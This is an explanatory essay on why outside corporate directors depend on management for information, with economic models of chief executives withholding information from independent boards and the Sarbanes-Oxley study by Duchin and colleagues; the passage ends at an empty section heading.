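# How outside directors depend on management for information

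## Outside directors and where their information comes from

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to oversee the company for them. The directors appoint the chief executive and set his or her pay, and they can dismiss the chief executive if things go badly. They also approve the biggest decisions, such as an acquisition or the sale of a division. Full-time managers run the business, and the directors meet every month or two to hear how it is going and vote on the managers' proposals. On the boards of large US companies, nearly all the directors now come from outside the company, and most of what they know about it comes from the managers they are supposed to check.

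### Who sits on a board

An inside director is a board member who is also an executive of the company. The chief executive almost always has a seat, and another senior manager sometimes does too. An outside director is a board member who is not an employee. An independent director is an outside director who also has no material tie to the company or its managers. Some outside directors are not independent, such as a retired executive of the company, a partner in its law firm or a banker who lends to it. Researchers call them affiliated or "grey" directors, because they draw no salary from the company but may still risk losing fees, business or old loyalties by opposing the chief executive.

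The distinction between outside and independent directors is fairly recent. Gordon (2007), in *The Rise of Independent Directors in the United States, 1950-2005*, dates the term "independent director" to the 1970s. In 1962 the New York Stock Exchange still accepted a description of an outside director as anyone not in management, which included the company's own banker and lawyer.

Most US public companies have boards of eight to 12 people and three or four committees, as Jones found in *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). The executive-search firm Spencer Stuart (2025) reviewed the proxy statements of 488 S&P 500 companies, which shareholders receive before the annual meeting. The average board had 10.7 members, of whom 9.2 were independent. On 65% of boards, the chief executive was the only member who was not independent, and so the only director who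 worked in the business every day. Many independent directors have experience running a company, since 31% are current or former chief executives, but their first-hand knowledge is usually of other companies.

### Monitoring and advising

Directors monitor managers when they check them and, if necessary, overrule them. Gordon distinguishes performance monitoring, which means judging whether the chief executive runs the business well, from controls monitoring, which means making sure that the accounts are accurate and employees obey the law. Directors also advise managers, for instance on whether to enter a new market or how to deal with a regulator.

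Outside directors need to know the company both to monitor its managers and to advise them. If profits fall by a fifth, a director deciding whether to blame the chief executive has to separate bad management from a bad year for the whole industry. For that she needs figures on orders, prices and costs, and some idea of what the managers knew when they made their plans. To monitor the company's controls, she needs to hear about the false invoice or the skipped safety inspection, which the people responsible have good reason to hide. An experienced retailer who joins the board of a chip maker can offer general good sense, but she must learn what the existing factories can do before she can say whether a new one is worth building.

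Directors and chief executives both think that boards could do these jobs better. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* of about 600 directors of US public companies, 81% indicated that their board could challenge management on strategy more effectively. PwC asked how the board could do so and let directors choose any number of answers, which probably raised the figure. In a 2025 Spencer Stuart study, only 22% of chief executives reported effective support from their board.

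### How directors learn about the company

Outside directors have little time to learn about the company. *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom* (Sikora, 2025) put an independent director's workload at more than 300 hours a year, up from under 250 a decade earlier. The figures come from a National Association of Corporate Directors survey, and it is unclear whether they cover one board or several; the average independent director at an S&P 500 company sits on 2.1 public boards. Public company directors told Spencer Stuart (2024) that they spent an average of 242 hours a year. In an earlier, undated survey, Spencer Stuart asked directors about their most complex board, and the average for public companies was 321 hours, including preparation and travel. Only 95 directors answered that question, some of them from private companies, and the apparent drop to 242 is hard to believe because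 70% of the 2024 respondents said their hours had increased. A fair estimate for one board is 240 to 320 hours a year, about what a chief executive who works 50 hours a week spends on the company in five or six weeks.

Outside directors spend much of their board time on the board pack, the papers that management prepares and sends them before a meeting. It covers financial results, progress on large projects, risks, and proposals that need a vote. The chief executive's staff write most of it, and the chief executive usually approves it. Managers therefore choose which measures appear, what to compare them with, and whether bad news gets its own page or a line in an appendix. An independent chair, which 42% of S&P 500 boards have, can influence the agenda. Any director can ask for another paper, but she must first suspect that something is missing. Delaware law, which governs most large US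 companies, allows directors to rely on such reports in good faith.

At board meetings, executives present their plans and results in person, and the chief executive normally decides which executives attend and what they cover. Directors control the questions, and executives have less chance to polish answers they must give on the spot, but long presentations leave less time for questions. Corporate Board Member surveyed just over 200 directors of US public companies in the fall of 2025 for *What Directors Think 2026* (2026). Of these directors, 58% wanted fewer presentations and more time for strategic planning, and 53% said that they do not often receive real-time data between meetings. S&P 500 boards meet 7.1 times a year on average, so a director without such data may be working from figures that are seven weeks old.

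Board committees do the detailed work on the accounts, execut

 pay and board nominations, and then report to the other directors. At a typical company in the Russell 3000, a broad index of US shares, about four of ten directors sit on the audit committee, according to Sikora's figures. The other six learn about the accounts mainly from the committee's chair, who is an outside director. But the committee works largely from papers that the finance chief's staff write, so unless the auditors bring something new, the chair can add judgment to those papers but few facts.

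Internal auditors are employees who test whether the company's procedures work. They usually report to the audit committee as well as to an executive, but a finance chief who sets their budget and has a say in their next job also has some control over what they examine. External auditors work for an outside accounting firm and examine the company's yearly accounts. Since 2002 the law has made the audit committee, rather than management, responsible for hiring, paying and overseeing them, so management has less control over them than over most of the board's other sources of information. But their work is limited to testing financial statements, largely against records that the company's own employees keep, and doesn't include reporting that a drug has side effects or that engineers distrust a new design.

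Outside directors can consult public sources such as newspapers, securities analysts' reports, competitors' results, regulators' databases and the share price. Management does not fully control any of these, but it writes the company's filings, which analysts and reporters use.

Directors can also talk to employees below senior management, on a plant visit or over lunch. Directors customarily tell the chief executive first, and managers often choose the site, set the date and come along. A director who goes alone avoids that control, as does an employee who writes directly to the audit committee. But someone has to initiate such contact, and an employee who bypasses their boss takes a risk.

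### Why reformers wanted independent directors

In the 1950s few people worried that outside directors depended on management for information, because directors were there mainly to advise. Gordon describes a typical board of that time as made up of the company's senior officers, some outsiders with close connections to the company, such as its banker or senior outside lawyer, and a few nominally independent members picked by the chief executive. These directors had little reason to challenge the chief executive, but many of them knew the company well.

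Scandals in the 1970s changed what people expected of directors. When the railroad Penn Central collapsed, critics asked why its directors had not been watching its performance. Revelations of widespread bribery and illegal campaign contributions by US companies then raised the same question about directors' oversight of company controls. Reformers concluded that a board's main job was to monitor management, and that people who owed their jobs or fees to the chief executive would not do it. Part of the trouble in both scandals was that directors did not know enough about what managers were doing, but the remedy dealt with directors' loyalties and left their supply of information largely unchanged.

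Managers at first resisted independent boards as a limit on their freedom, but many came to accept them during the hostile takeovers of the 1980s. Delaware judges were more willing to defer to a decision on a contested deal if independent directors had made it, so an independent board could help managers fend off an unwelcome bidder. Managers also came to prefer independent boards to more government regulation. Meanwhile, reformers tried to make directors independent in practice as well as in name. They pressed for nominating committees without executives, for pay in company shares, and for a "lead director" to head the outsiders. Gordon cites a 1989 book by Jay Lorsch and Elizabeth MacIver, who still thought the independent director more likely to be a "pawn" than a "potentate".

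### The Sarbanes-Oxley rules

Enron and WorldCom, two of the largest US companies, went bankrupt in 2001 and 2002 amid accounting fraud. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which turned independent audit committees from good practice into a legal requirement. *When Are Outside Directors Effective?* (Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas, 2007) summarises the parts of the Act that concern boards. Section 301 requires every member of a listed company's audit committee to be independent, meaning that they take no consulting, advisory or other fee from the company except for serving as a director, and are not affiliated with the company or a subsidiary.

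The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq went further, in rules that the Securities and Exchange Commission approved in 2003. A majority of the board must be independent, and the committees that set pay and nominate directors must have a minimum number of independent members. The New York exchange exempts companies with a 50% shareholder from the majority rule. Both exchanges also tightened the definition of independence. An independent director may have no material relationship with the company, directly or through another organisation. Directors fail the test if they work for a firm that does business with the company, or if they or a close relative worked for the company in the previous three years or have a connection with its auditor.

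Companies responded quickly. In the data that Duchin and colleagues used, the share of companies with a majority-independent board rose from about 76% in 2000 to 94% by 2005. Independent directors' share of nominating committee seats rose from 72% to 92% between 1998 and 2005. Their share of all board seats depends on the sample of companies.

| Source | Companies | Independent share of directors |
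|---|---|---|
| Gordon | Large US public companies | About 20% in 1950, about 75% in 2005 |
| Duchin and colleagues | Companies in the database of the Investor Responsibility Research Center | 59–61% in 1996–2000, 71% in 2005 |
| Spencer Stuart | S&P 500 | 78% in 1998, 86% in 2025 |

The largest companies tend to have the most independent boards, and *Proxy Season 2026* (Kim and Huang, 2026) still finds a gap between the S&P 500 and the wider Russell 3000, so the 86% is not a direct continuation of the 71%. Gordon's early figures are rough because he combined studies that used different definitions. For the years before 1970, he also had to assume the 1970 split between affiliated and independent directors, which he thinks probably overstates the share of independents. Boards have clearly become more independent, but they have little room left to increase that share. As long as the chief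 executive keeps a seat, the average S&P 500 board cannot exceed about 91%.

### Ties and first-hand knowledge

A director can pass all of these tests of independence while knowing nothing about the company's business. The tests make this more likely, because most of the ties they rule out are also ways of getting to know a company, such as working there, supplying it or auditing it. A banker on a 1950s board may not have judged the chief executive impartially, because the chief executive gave him business, but he had seen the money moving in and out of the company's accounts.

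Economists call the gap between what managers know about a company and what outsiders know information asymmetry. Duchin and colleagues distinguish it from uncertainty. Neither the managers nor the outside directors of an oil company know next year's oil price, but the managers may learn that a well is dry weeks before any outside director does. Information cost is the time, effort or money an outsider needs to become informed about the company. It is presumably low for a supermarket chain, whose shops a director can visit and whose margins she can compare with those of its rivals, and high for a company with one experimental drug and many unpublished results.

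Gordon is less worried about the gap than most. He argues that between 1950 and 2005, regulators and accounting bodies forced companies to disclose far more, share prices came to reflect more of what mattered, and directors could judge a chief executive by the share price without much private information. He adds that people with inside knowledge tend to overrate the company's plans. His argument holds up fairly well for monitoring performance but less well for monitoring controls, because share prices reflect mainly what outsiders have been able to find out, and those outsiders rely on disclosures written by managers. A director cannot learn from the share price about a fraud or a faulty part that nobody outside the company has heard of. The lack of first-hand knowledge also matters more at some companies than at others. Duchin and colleagues found that adding outside directors improved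 performance where information about the company was easy to get and reduced it where the information was hard to get.

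## Why a manager may tell an independent board less

Outside directors may do badly at a company that is hard to understand because they know too little about it. Another reason economists have suggested is that the chief executive tells them less because they are independent. Adams and Ferreira (2007) built the best-known model of this in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*. In it, the chief executive wants good advice from the directors and can get it only by telling them what he knows. But he also wants to stay in charge, and directors who know more are more likely to overrule him, so he may withhold information if they are independent enough.

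### The friendly-board model

Adams and Ferreira (2005) set out the model in detail in a working paper of the same title. It has four stages:

1. Shareholders hire a chief executive and elect a board whose independence, I, lies between 0 and 1.
2. The company faces an unusual decision, such as whether to enter a new line of business. The chief executive learns which set of projects is worth considering. With probability c he alone learns this, and he decides whether to tell the directors. With probability 1 − c they find out as well.
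3. The directors have time to investigate one set of projects. If they know which set matters, they discover the best project in it. Otherwise they learn nothing useful. They also choose a monitoring intensity, π, which is the probability that they will manage to impose their own choice.
4. With probability π the board imposes its project. Otherwise the chief executive chooses, after listening to the board's advice.

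I measures how willing directors are to act against the chief executive, not the share of board members who are independent. Monitoring costs the directors π²/(2I). This cost is high for directors whose careers depend on the chief executive, and it falls as I rises. Shareholders cannot just tell directors to be lenient, because directors who have learned something useful will want to act on it. They can only elect people who are reluctant to oppose him. Since boards change slowly, the chief executive can expect a friendly board to stay that way.

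Each project is a number, y, and the best one, ε, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Shareholders lose (y − ε)², so doubling a project's distance from the best one quadruples their loss. The directors share the shareholders' aim but also bear the cost of monitoring. The chief executive prefers ε − g, where g is his bias, and he gains a benefit, v, from making the choice himself. He may enjoy power for its own sake, or he may fear that subordinates will stop respecting a boss whom the board has overruled. Adams and Ferreira quote Joseph Bower, who wrote in 2002 that formally overruling a chief executive was "tantamount to firing" him.

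Suppose that, in the last stage of the model, the chief executive has kept control and the directors know which project is best. They also know that he will choose a project g below the one he believes is best, so they have a reason to exaggerate, and he discounts what they tell him. Economists call this cheap talk, because the speaker gives up nothing by sending a message and the listener cannot check it. Crawford and Sobel (1982) showed how much a speaker can convey when he and the listener want different things. In Adams and Ferreira's setting, the directors can credibly tell the chief executive only which of a few ranges the best project lies in, and there are fewer ranges when his bias is larger.

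Even a rough range from the board helps the manager. Without advice, his average squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The error that remains after an informed board advises him, σ², is about 0.031 if g is 0.1. If g is 1/4 or more, the directors cannot credibly tell him anything, so informing them does not improve the advice he gets.

How hard the directors monitor depends on what they know. If they know the best project, they can replace the chief executive's choice with it, which saves shareholders σ² + g² on average. If he has told them nothing, they can only pick the midpoint, 1/2. That saves g², because they don't share his bias but know as little as he does about which project is best. Weighing these savings against the cost of monitoring, an informed board chooses π = I(σ² + g²) and an uninformed board chooses π = Ig². So if the chief executive shares what he knows, the chance that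 the board will overrule him rises by Iσ², an increase that is larger when the board is more independent.

He therefore tells the directors what he knows only if

(1/12 − σ²) + Iσ² × σ² − Iσ² × v ≥ 0.

The first term is his gain from better advice. The second is a small consolation: if directors are going to impose a project on him, he would rather they knew what they were doing. The third is the control he expects to lose. When v is greater than σ², the third term outweighs the other two once I rises above

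I′ = (1/12 − σ²) / [σ²(v − σ²)].

The chief executive tells everything to a board at or below I′ and nothing to a board above it.

For example, if g is 0.1, v is 3, and the directors never find out for themselves, I′ is about 0.57. Shareholders lose an average of 0.040 with a board at that level of independence, and 0.093 with a fully independent board, which the manager tells nothing.

However, this result requires the chief executive to have an extreme taste for control. When g is 0.1, he confides even in a fully independent board unless v is above about 1.73, which is more than 20 times his whole loss from choosing without advice. He risks little by talking because monitoring is so burdensome in the model that a fully independent board overrules him only 4% of the time when it is informed and 1% when it is not. If monitoring were a tenth as burdensome, a v of just over 0.20 would be enough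 to silence him. Adams and Ferreira show that a board can lose information by being independent, but their model does not measure how often this happens or how much harm it does.

How independent a board shareholders should want depends on how much the chief executive cares about control. If he cares little, they should want a fully independent board, since he will tell it everything anyway. If he cares more, they may do best with a board at I′, which monitors less but knows more. If he cares a great deal, I′ is so low that the board would hardly monitor at all. Shareholders may then prefer a fully independent board, even though he will tell it nothing, and hope that the directors find out for themselves. When c is high, the directors are unlikely to do so, and shareholders always choose a board friendly enough that he will share information with it.

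Adams and Ferreira thought that parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act would make independent boards more useful by making it easier for directors to get information. For example, the Act made chief executives and finance chiefs certify the accounts, which gives directors more hard information. But they warned that adding independent directors without giving them better access to information would not be enough.

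### Splitting the work between two boards

In Germany and several other European countries, companies have both a management board and a supervisory board. In Adams and Ferreira's model, if one board only advises the chief executive and the other only monitors him, he tells the advisers everything because they cannot overrule him. If v is greater than σ², he tells the monitors nothing, and would still tell them nothing if they were less independent. Shareholders therefore lose nothing by choosing the toughest monitors they can find.

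The drawback is that the monitors know only what they find out for themselves, which they manage to do with probability 1 − c. A single board can use what the chief executive tells it both to advise him and to check him, so it does better when he will talk to it. Adams and Ferreira find that a single board is at least as good for shareholders as two boards when v is fairly low, and that two boards are better once v passes a certain level. They mention Clarke and Bostock's (1997) complaint that German supervisors often hear little from managers, and answer that this may sometimes be worth accepting.

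This result depends on the advisers not telling the monitors what they learn from the manager, since otherwise the two boards would act as one. The German system also fits the model imperfectly, because a German management board consists of the executives who run the company rather than advisers.

Adams and Ferreira suggest that a US audit committee could work somewhat like a supervisory board and should therefore be fully independent, as the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires. But the committee's members also sit on the full board, so whatever the chief executive tells the board when he asks for advice also gives them information they can use to monitor him.

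### Who should make the decision

Harris and Raviv (2008), in *A Theory of Board Control and Size*, ask whether insiders or outsiders should control a board when each group knows something that the other does not. A 2005 draft by Harris and Raviv gives the details. The board has to choose the scale, s, of some investment, such as how big a factory to build. The company's profit is

π0 − (s − (a + p))²,

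where π0 is the most it could earn (and has nothing to do with the monitoring intensity π). The insiders know a, which might be what the existing factories can do. The outside directors can learn p, which might be the outlook for the whole industry, but only if they put in the effort. The ideal scale is a + p. The outsiders want that scale, but the insiders want a + p + b, because they enjoy running something bigger. Whichever group controls the board can choose the scale itself or leave the choice to the other group.

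In a simplified example, everyone knows p, but only the manager knows a, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. He wants a factory that is 0.1 too big. If the directors believed any number he gave them, he would add 0.1 to the truth. They would expect that and subtract 0.1, so he would add more, and so on. The directors therefore can't believe any precise number he gives them.

The manager can credibly say only whether a is below or above 0.3. If he says "below 0.3", the directors' best guess is 0.15, and if he says "above 0.3", it is 0.65. A manager who knows that a is exactly 0.3 wants a scale of 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both. He prefers the small factory if a is lower and the large one if it is higher, so he has no reason to lie. A dividing line at 0.5 would not work, because the directors would then choose 0.25 or 0.75, and a manager who knew that a was 0.45 would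 want 0.55 and claim that a was above the line. He also cannot credibly choose among three ranges, because the lowest dividing line would have to be below zero.

If the directors decide based on this message, they lose 0.031 on average because they still don't know exactly what size is best. If they let the manager decide, his bias makes the factory exactly 0.1 too big, and they lose only b² = 0.01.

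Now suppose that the directors have some chance, q, of learning a for themselves. When they do, they choose the right scale and lose nothing. Their average loss is (1 − q) × 0.031, which is less than 0.01 only if q is above about 0.68. Directors who have to make the decision themselves would need to discover the manager's information more than two-thirds of the time to do better than he would. That threshold depends heavily on his bias:

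| Manager's bias, b | Ranges he can credibly choose among | Loss if the board decides on his message | Loss if the manager decides | q needed for the board to do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.0025 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.68 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.34 |
| 0.3 | 1, so he conveys nothing | 0.083 | 0.090 | None |

As the manager's bias, b, grows, he can credibly tell the directors less, but they also have less reason to let him decide. When b is 0.3, nothing he says is credible, yet the directors do slightly better by choosing 0.5 without his information than by leaving the choice to him.

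The threshold of 0.68 applies only to a board that must decide for itself. In Harris and Raviv's model, outsiders who control the board can let the manager decide whenever they have failed to learn anything. With b = 0.1, a board with that option would never do worse than the manager. In *Advising and Monitoring CEOs*, Baldenius, Melumad and Meng (2010) also let the board veto the manager's plan if it learns *a* after leaving the decision to him. The directors then lose something only when they fail to learn *a*, whoever decides. Their loss is (1 − q) × 0.031 if the board decides and (1 − q) × 0.01 if the manager does, so q doesn't affect which is better. The lesson for a real board is to let a mildly biased manager decide but keep the right to stop him.

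Harris and Raviv argue that shareholders may still want insiders in control because of the outsiders' own information, p, which the example leaves out. Outside directors who know p keep too many decisions for themselves, because they cannot commit to delegating more. They may also make less effort to learn p if they control the board. An insider-controlled board never hands a decision to uninformed outsiders, so they have to learn something before they can decide. Adding more outsiders does not solve the effort problem, because each director can then leave more of the work to the rest.

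Harris and Raviv's case for insider control is clearest in a company where outsiders would always leave the decision to the insiders. This happens only when the insiders' information matters more than six times as much as the outsiders', measured by standard deviation. When the two kinds of information matter about equally, shareholders generally do better with outsiders in control. Harris and Raviv suggest that high-technology start-ups are likely to suit insider control. Most large, established companies probably don't meet the sixfold threshold, and a mature retailer almost certainly doesn't.

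Harris and Raviv see less value in independent audit committees than Adams and Ferreira do. In their version of the model, managers know the company's true earnings, while the outsiders on the committee know only part of what the managers know. Managers want to overstate earnings, but not by too much, because they may get caught. If this bias is small compared with what managers alone know, an independent committee will leave the earnings figure to them, and it makes no difference who controls the committee. Harris and Raviv note that Romano (2005), looking at earlier research, found little link between independent audit committees and accurate accounts. But reformers were most worried about companies whose managers badly wanted to inflate earnings. At those companies the bias is large, so by Harris and Raviv's own reasoning the outsiders should keep control.

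### Whether directors can make silence costly

Adams and Ferreira assume that directors cannot punish a chief executive for keeping quiet. They argue that directors spend so little time at the company that they may not know what information they need. Sometimes the chief executive has nothing to report, and directors who cannot tell whether he is withholding information would risk punishing him unfairly.

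This assumption is fair for the kind of decision in the model, which the company has not faced before. It is less convincing for information that every board knows to ask for, such as the company's cash balance or the number of workers injured last month. A board can demand those figures by a fixed date and treat a missing one as a warning, although a chief executive can still report selectively without saying anything false. The model therefore applies better to advice about a new market than to routine checks on the accounts or safety.

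Directors can also refuse to approve what they do not understand. Harris and Raviv describe experiments by Gillette and colleagues (2003), in which uninformed outsiders could veto projects. The informed insiders wanted every project to go ahead, even those that would lose money. In the vast majority of cases the participants accepted only the good projects, although in theory the outsiders might have vetoed everything.

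However, the average project in these experiments was bad, so the outsiders had good reason to reject a project they knew nothing about. Harris and Raviv suspect that the outsiders would have accepted everything if the average project had been good. The average proposal that reaches the board of a healthy company probably does look good. A director there cannot easily threaten to reject everything, because the chief executive knows that this would mean turning down profitable projects.

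Directors may also be able to learn from other managers. Raheja (2005), in *Determinants of Board Size and Composition*, models a board on which several senior managers sit alongside the chief executive, each hoping to succeed him. Outside directors help choose the next chief executive, so they can reward a manager who tells them a project is poor. Adding insiders increases competition for the job, which gives them more reason to speak up, but it also gives them more votes. Adding outsiders restores the balance of votes but makes the board larger and harder to coordinate. In Vanderbilt University's *Three years into Sarbanes-Oxley, Vanderbilt professor cautions it may worsen board performance* (2005), Raheja recommends more managers on the boards of fast-moving technology companies and more outsiders in mature industries. She warns against boards on which the chief executive is the only manager,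 which is now the usual arrangement at S&P 500 companies.

### Who picks the board, and how tough it is

Adams and Ferreira also assume that shareholders choose the board. They concede that shareholders often have little control over it in practice, but hope that activist investors and the threat of a takeover will push companies towards the right kind of board. If they don't, many companies may have boards that are too friendly or too independent. The chief executive would still decide what to tell the directors based on how likely they are to overrule him, whoever elected them.

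Baldenius and colleagues model a chief executive who picks the directors himself. Some directors are monitors, who try to uncover what he knows, and the rest are advisers, who look for new information. A chief executive with a small bias chooses fewer monitors than shareholders would. But one whose bias is just large enough for shareholders to want the board to take over the decision may choose more monitors than shareholders would. He accepts the closer scrutiny because a board with fewer advisers is less likely to have ideas of its own, and so is more willing to leave the decision to him.

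Baldenius and colleagues conclude that a law requiring more monitors can help shareholders only when the chief executive's bias is small, and so does harm where the conflict of interest is worst. That conclusion depends on the awkward assumption that directors picked by the chief executive still act purely in the shareholders' interest when they decide whether to let him make the decision. If he can pick directors who will simply side with him, he does not need to accept monitors. Independent directors are also not necessarily monitors. A former regulator and a former entrepreneur may both be independent, but the regulator is more likely to monitor and the entrepreneur to advise.

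The chief executive can also keep control by choosing a project that only he understands. The larger the range of possible values for a, the more the board loses by deciding without him. Baldenius and colleagues suggest that shareholders can sometimes prevent this by electing a board of mostly advisers before he chooses the project. Such a board is more likely to have useful information of its own, so it will keep the decision, and he gains nothing by making the project harder to follow. In Adams and Ferreira's model, c is a fixed feature of the company. If managers can choose how hard a company is to understand, a tough board may face a chief executive who tells it less and a business that is harder to understand.

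The assumption that independent directors monitor more toughly is also questionable. Adams and Ferreira accept that insiders might be the better monitors, because they know more about the business and what the chief executive is doing. If so, the ideal board would consist of insiders. They set this possibility aside mainly because it contradicts what most reformers believe, which is a weak reason. The assumption can also fail because a director who meets every legal test of independence may be a friend of the chief executive and never oppose him. A company that replaces its banker on the board with such a friend raises its share of independent directors without changing I, so the chief executive will be as open with the board as before and the board will monitor no more toughly.

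Adams and Ferreira (2009), in *Strong Managers, Weak Boards?*, add the chief executive's shareholding to the model. A chief executive who owns more of the company gains more when its projects succeed, so he is more willing to share information with an independent board. He is less willing if he gets more private benefit from control. Paying him partly in shares may therefore let shareholders elect an independent board and still have him share information with it.

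These models are hard to test directly because researchers rarely see what a chief executive knew but did not tell the board. Comparing profits at companies with more and fewer outside directors is easier, but Harris and Raviv explain that this can mislead because a company chooses its board to suit its business. If its managers' private information becomes more important, for instance, both its profits and the best number of outside directors may change without either causing the other. A better test needs companies that changed their boards because someone outside the company forced them to.

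## The Sarbanes-Oxley test of when outside directors help

The Sarbanes-Oxley rules forced some US companies to add independent directors, while others already met the requirements. In a 2010 study in the *Journal of Financial Economics*, Duchin and colleagues compared the two groups and tested whether the new directors' effect on performance depended on how hard each company was for an outsider to understand.

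### Why a plain comparison misleads

If companies with more independent directors earn lower profits, the directors may be the cause. But low profits may instead have led the companies to bring in outsiders, as Hermalin and Weisbach argued in 1998, or something else may have affected both, as Harris and Raviv warned. Economists call this problem endogeneity. A larger sample does not solve it, because the same ambiguity applies to every company in the sample.

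### Noncompliance as an instrument

Duchin and colleagues looked at companies' audit committees in 2000, two years before Congress passed the Act, and called a company noncompliant if any committee member was not independent. In their July 2007 draft, 36% of companies were noncompliant. Independent directors held 53% of the board seats at these companies and 70% at the compliant ones. After allowing for differences in size, age and debt, the independent share rose by 11.3 percentage points more at noncompliant companies than at compliant ones between 2000 and 2005, or about one seat on a board of ten.

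Noncompliance serves as an instrument, a variable that changes the supposed cause (here, the board) and affects the outcome only through that cause. The first stage predicts how much each company's share of independent directors will rise, using its compliance in 2000 and a few other characteristics. The second stage compares changes in performance with these predicted rises instead of the actual ones. Hiring outsiders because profits are collapsing therefore does not increase a company's predicted rise.

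For example, suppose return on assets rose by one percentage point more at noncompliant companies than at compliant ones. The share of independent directors rose by 11.3 points more at the noncompliant companies, so the estimated effect of a ten-point increase in that share would be a gain of about 0.9 points in return on assets. This estimate is correct only if noncompliance in 2000 affected later performance solely through the board, an assumption that Duchin and colleagues state explicitly.

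The study measures independent directors, a narrower group than the outside directors in its title. A new independent director might have replaced an executive or an affiliated director, such as the company's lawyer. In the draft, just over half of the noncompliant companies already had a majority-independent board. The study therefore partly tests the effect of replacing outsiders who have ties to the company with outsiders who don't, whereas the models of Harris and Raviv and of Raheja compare outsiders with insiders.

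### How the study measures performance and information cost

The study measures performance by return on assets, Tobin's Q and the return to shareholders. Return on assets is a year's operating profit, before depreciation, divided by total assets. A company with assets of $100 million and a profit of $15 million has a return of 0.15, or 15%, which was about average for these companies in 2000. Tobin's Q compares what investors think a company is worth with the value of its assets. Duchin and colleagues approximate it by adding the market value of the shares to the company's debts and dividing by the assets shown in its accounts. A Q of 2 means investors value the company at twice what its accounts show, usually because they expect it to grow.

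To measure information cost, Duchin and colleagues used the quarterly earnings forecasts of securities analysts. They assumed that an outsider can learn about a company more cheaply if:

- many analysts publish forecasts for it;
- the average forecast turns out to be close to actual earnings (a small forecast error);
- the analysts' forecasts are close to one another (low dispersion).

In the draft, Duchin and colleagues adjusted the number of analysts for company size, because large companies attract more analysts whatever their business. They then averaged each company's rankings on the three measures into an index, which runs from 1 (easy to understand) to 3 (hard to understand) in the draft and from 0 to 1 in the published paper. They gave each company a single score for the whole period because fewer than 2% of companies moved between the easy and hard groups from 2000 to 2005.

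### The equation

Leaving out the control variables, the central equation is

ΔV = βΔI + γ(C × ΔI).

ΔV is the change in a company's performance between 2000 and 2005, ΔI is the change in the share of its directors who are independent, and C is its information cost. Using changes rather than levels removes permanent differences between companies, such as one always being more profitable than another.

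The effect of adding independent directors is β + γC, so it varies with the company's index, C. A negative γ means that extra independent directors help less, or harm more, as information becomes harder to get. In the draft, β is 0.629 and γ is −0.340 for return on assets. At a company with an index of 1, raising the independent share from zero to 100% increases return on assets by 0.629 − 0.340 = 0.289, so a rise of ten percentage points increases it by 0.029. At a company with an index of 3, the same ten-point rise reduces return on assets by 0.039. The effect becomes negative above an index of 1.85, a little below the middle of the scale.

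The models of Harris and Raviv and of Raheja imply a negative γ, but they describe the best board for a company. If every company already had its best board, a forced change could only do harm. Duchin and colleagues therefore allow for the possibility that a chief executive benefits from an insider-controlled board and keeps outsiders off it even where they would be useful. The rules should then help shareholders at companies that are easy to understand and hurt them at companies that are hard to understand.

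### The results

Tung's *The Puzzle of Independent Directors* (2011) gives the main published estimates, which compare the quarter of companies with the lowest information cost to the quarter with the highest. The draft's estimates are for companies at the two ends of its index. All the estimates are of the effect of raising the independent share of the board by ten percentage points.

| Measure | Published, low cost | Published, high cost | 2007 draft, low cost | 2007 draft, high cost |
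|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return on assets | +1.3 points | −1.7 points | +2.9 points | −3.9 points |
| Tobin's Q | +8.1% | −15.8% | +19.3% | −31.3% |
| Return to shareholders | +3.8% a year | −2.4% a year | +88 points over five years | −69 points over five years |

The published effects on return on assets and Q are about half as large as the draft's. This may be partly because the average company in the top or bottom quarter is less extreme than one at either end of the index. The draft's figures for Q are also changes in logarithms, equivalent to a rise of about 21% and a fall of about 27%.

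Both versions find that adding outside directors helps firms when information about them is easy to get and hurts firms when it is hard to get. In the draft, γ was negative for all nine combinations of the three information measures and three performance measures, and statistically significant in eight. When Duchin and colleagues instead defined noncompliance as lacking a majority-independent board, γ was again negative, though the effects were weaker.

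Without the information term, the draft's estimates were not statistically significant. A 10-percentage-point increase in the share of independent directors was associated with a fall of less than 0.1 percentage points in return on assets and a fall of 3% in Q. Tung confirms that the average effects in the published version were not significant either.

In the published paper, Duchin and colleagues also test whether expertise explains the results. They control for directors' financial expertise and for whether directors were academics, or executives or consultants at another company. The main result held, and expertise had no significant effect on performance. They conclude that independent directors may matter more as monitors than as advisers, since expertise should be more useful for advice. The test supports this conclusion only weakly, because none of these categories shows whether a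 director knows anything about the particular business.

### Earlier studies that found no effect

Before this study, researchers had generally failed to find a link between independent boards and performance; Tung cites Bhagat and Black (2002) and Hermalin and Weisbach (2003). Duchin and colleagues suggest that the good and bad effects had cancelled out. If a researcher pooled equal numbers of companies from the two ends of the draft's index, a gain of 2.9 points in return on assets at one end and a loss of 3.9 at the other would average to a loss of 0.5, which is easy to miss among the other things that affect profits.

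Duchin and colleagues also blame endogeneity. When they repeated the draft's analysis using the actual changes in boards instead of the instrument, a ten-point increase in the share of independent directors was associated with a gain of only 0.5 points at companies with low information costs and a loss of 0.6 points at those with high costs. So they needed the instrument, as well as the separation of companies by information cost, to find large effects. The average effect would also be zero if independent directors made no difference at any company.

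### Whether companies already allowed for information cost

If outside directors do worse at companies that are hard to understand, those companies should choose fewer of them. Duchin and colleagues found that such companies chose only slightly fewer. In the draft of their paper, independent directors held 62.3% of seats at companies that were easy to understand and 55.4% at those that were hard to understand in 1996, a gap of 6.9 points. The gap fell to 3.8 points in 2000 and 2.0 in 2005. According to Tung, one estimate in the published paper is a gap of 2.7 points between the top and bottom quarters.

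Duchin and colleagues argue in the draft that pressure to comply with Sarbanes-Oxley made companies pay less attention to information when choosing directors. That may partly explain why the gap narrowed after 2002. But the gap had already shrunk by 3.1 points between 1996 and 2000, more than in the next five years, so something other than the Act must have started the trend.

The noncompliant companies also did not appear to have a good reason to avoid independent directors. If they had avoided them because outsiders could not understand the company, their information costs should have been higher than those of compliant companies. Their costs were slightly lower on all three measures. The draft describes these differences as statistically insignificant, but its table gives a t-statistic of 2.45 for forecast dispersion, and researchers usually treat values above about 2 as significant.

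### What analysts know and what directors know

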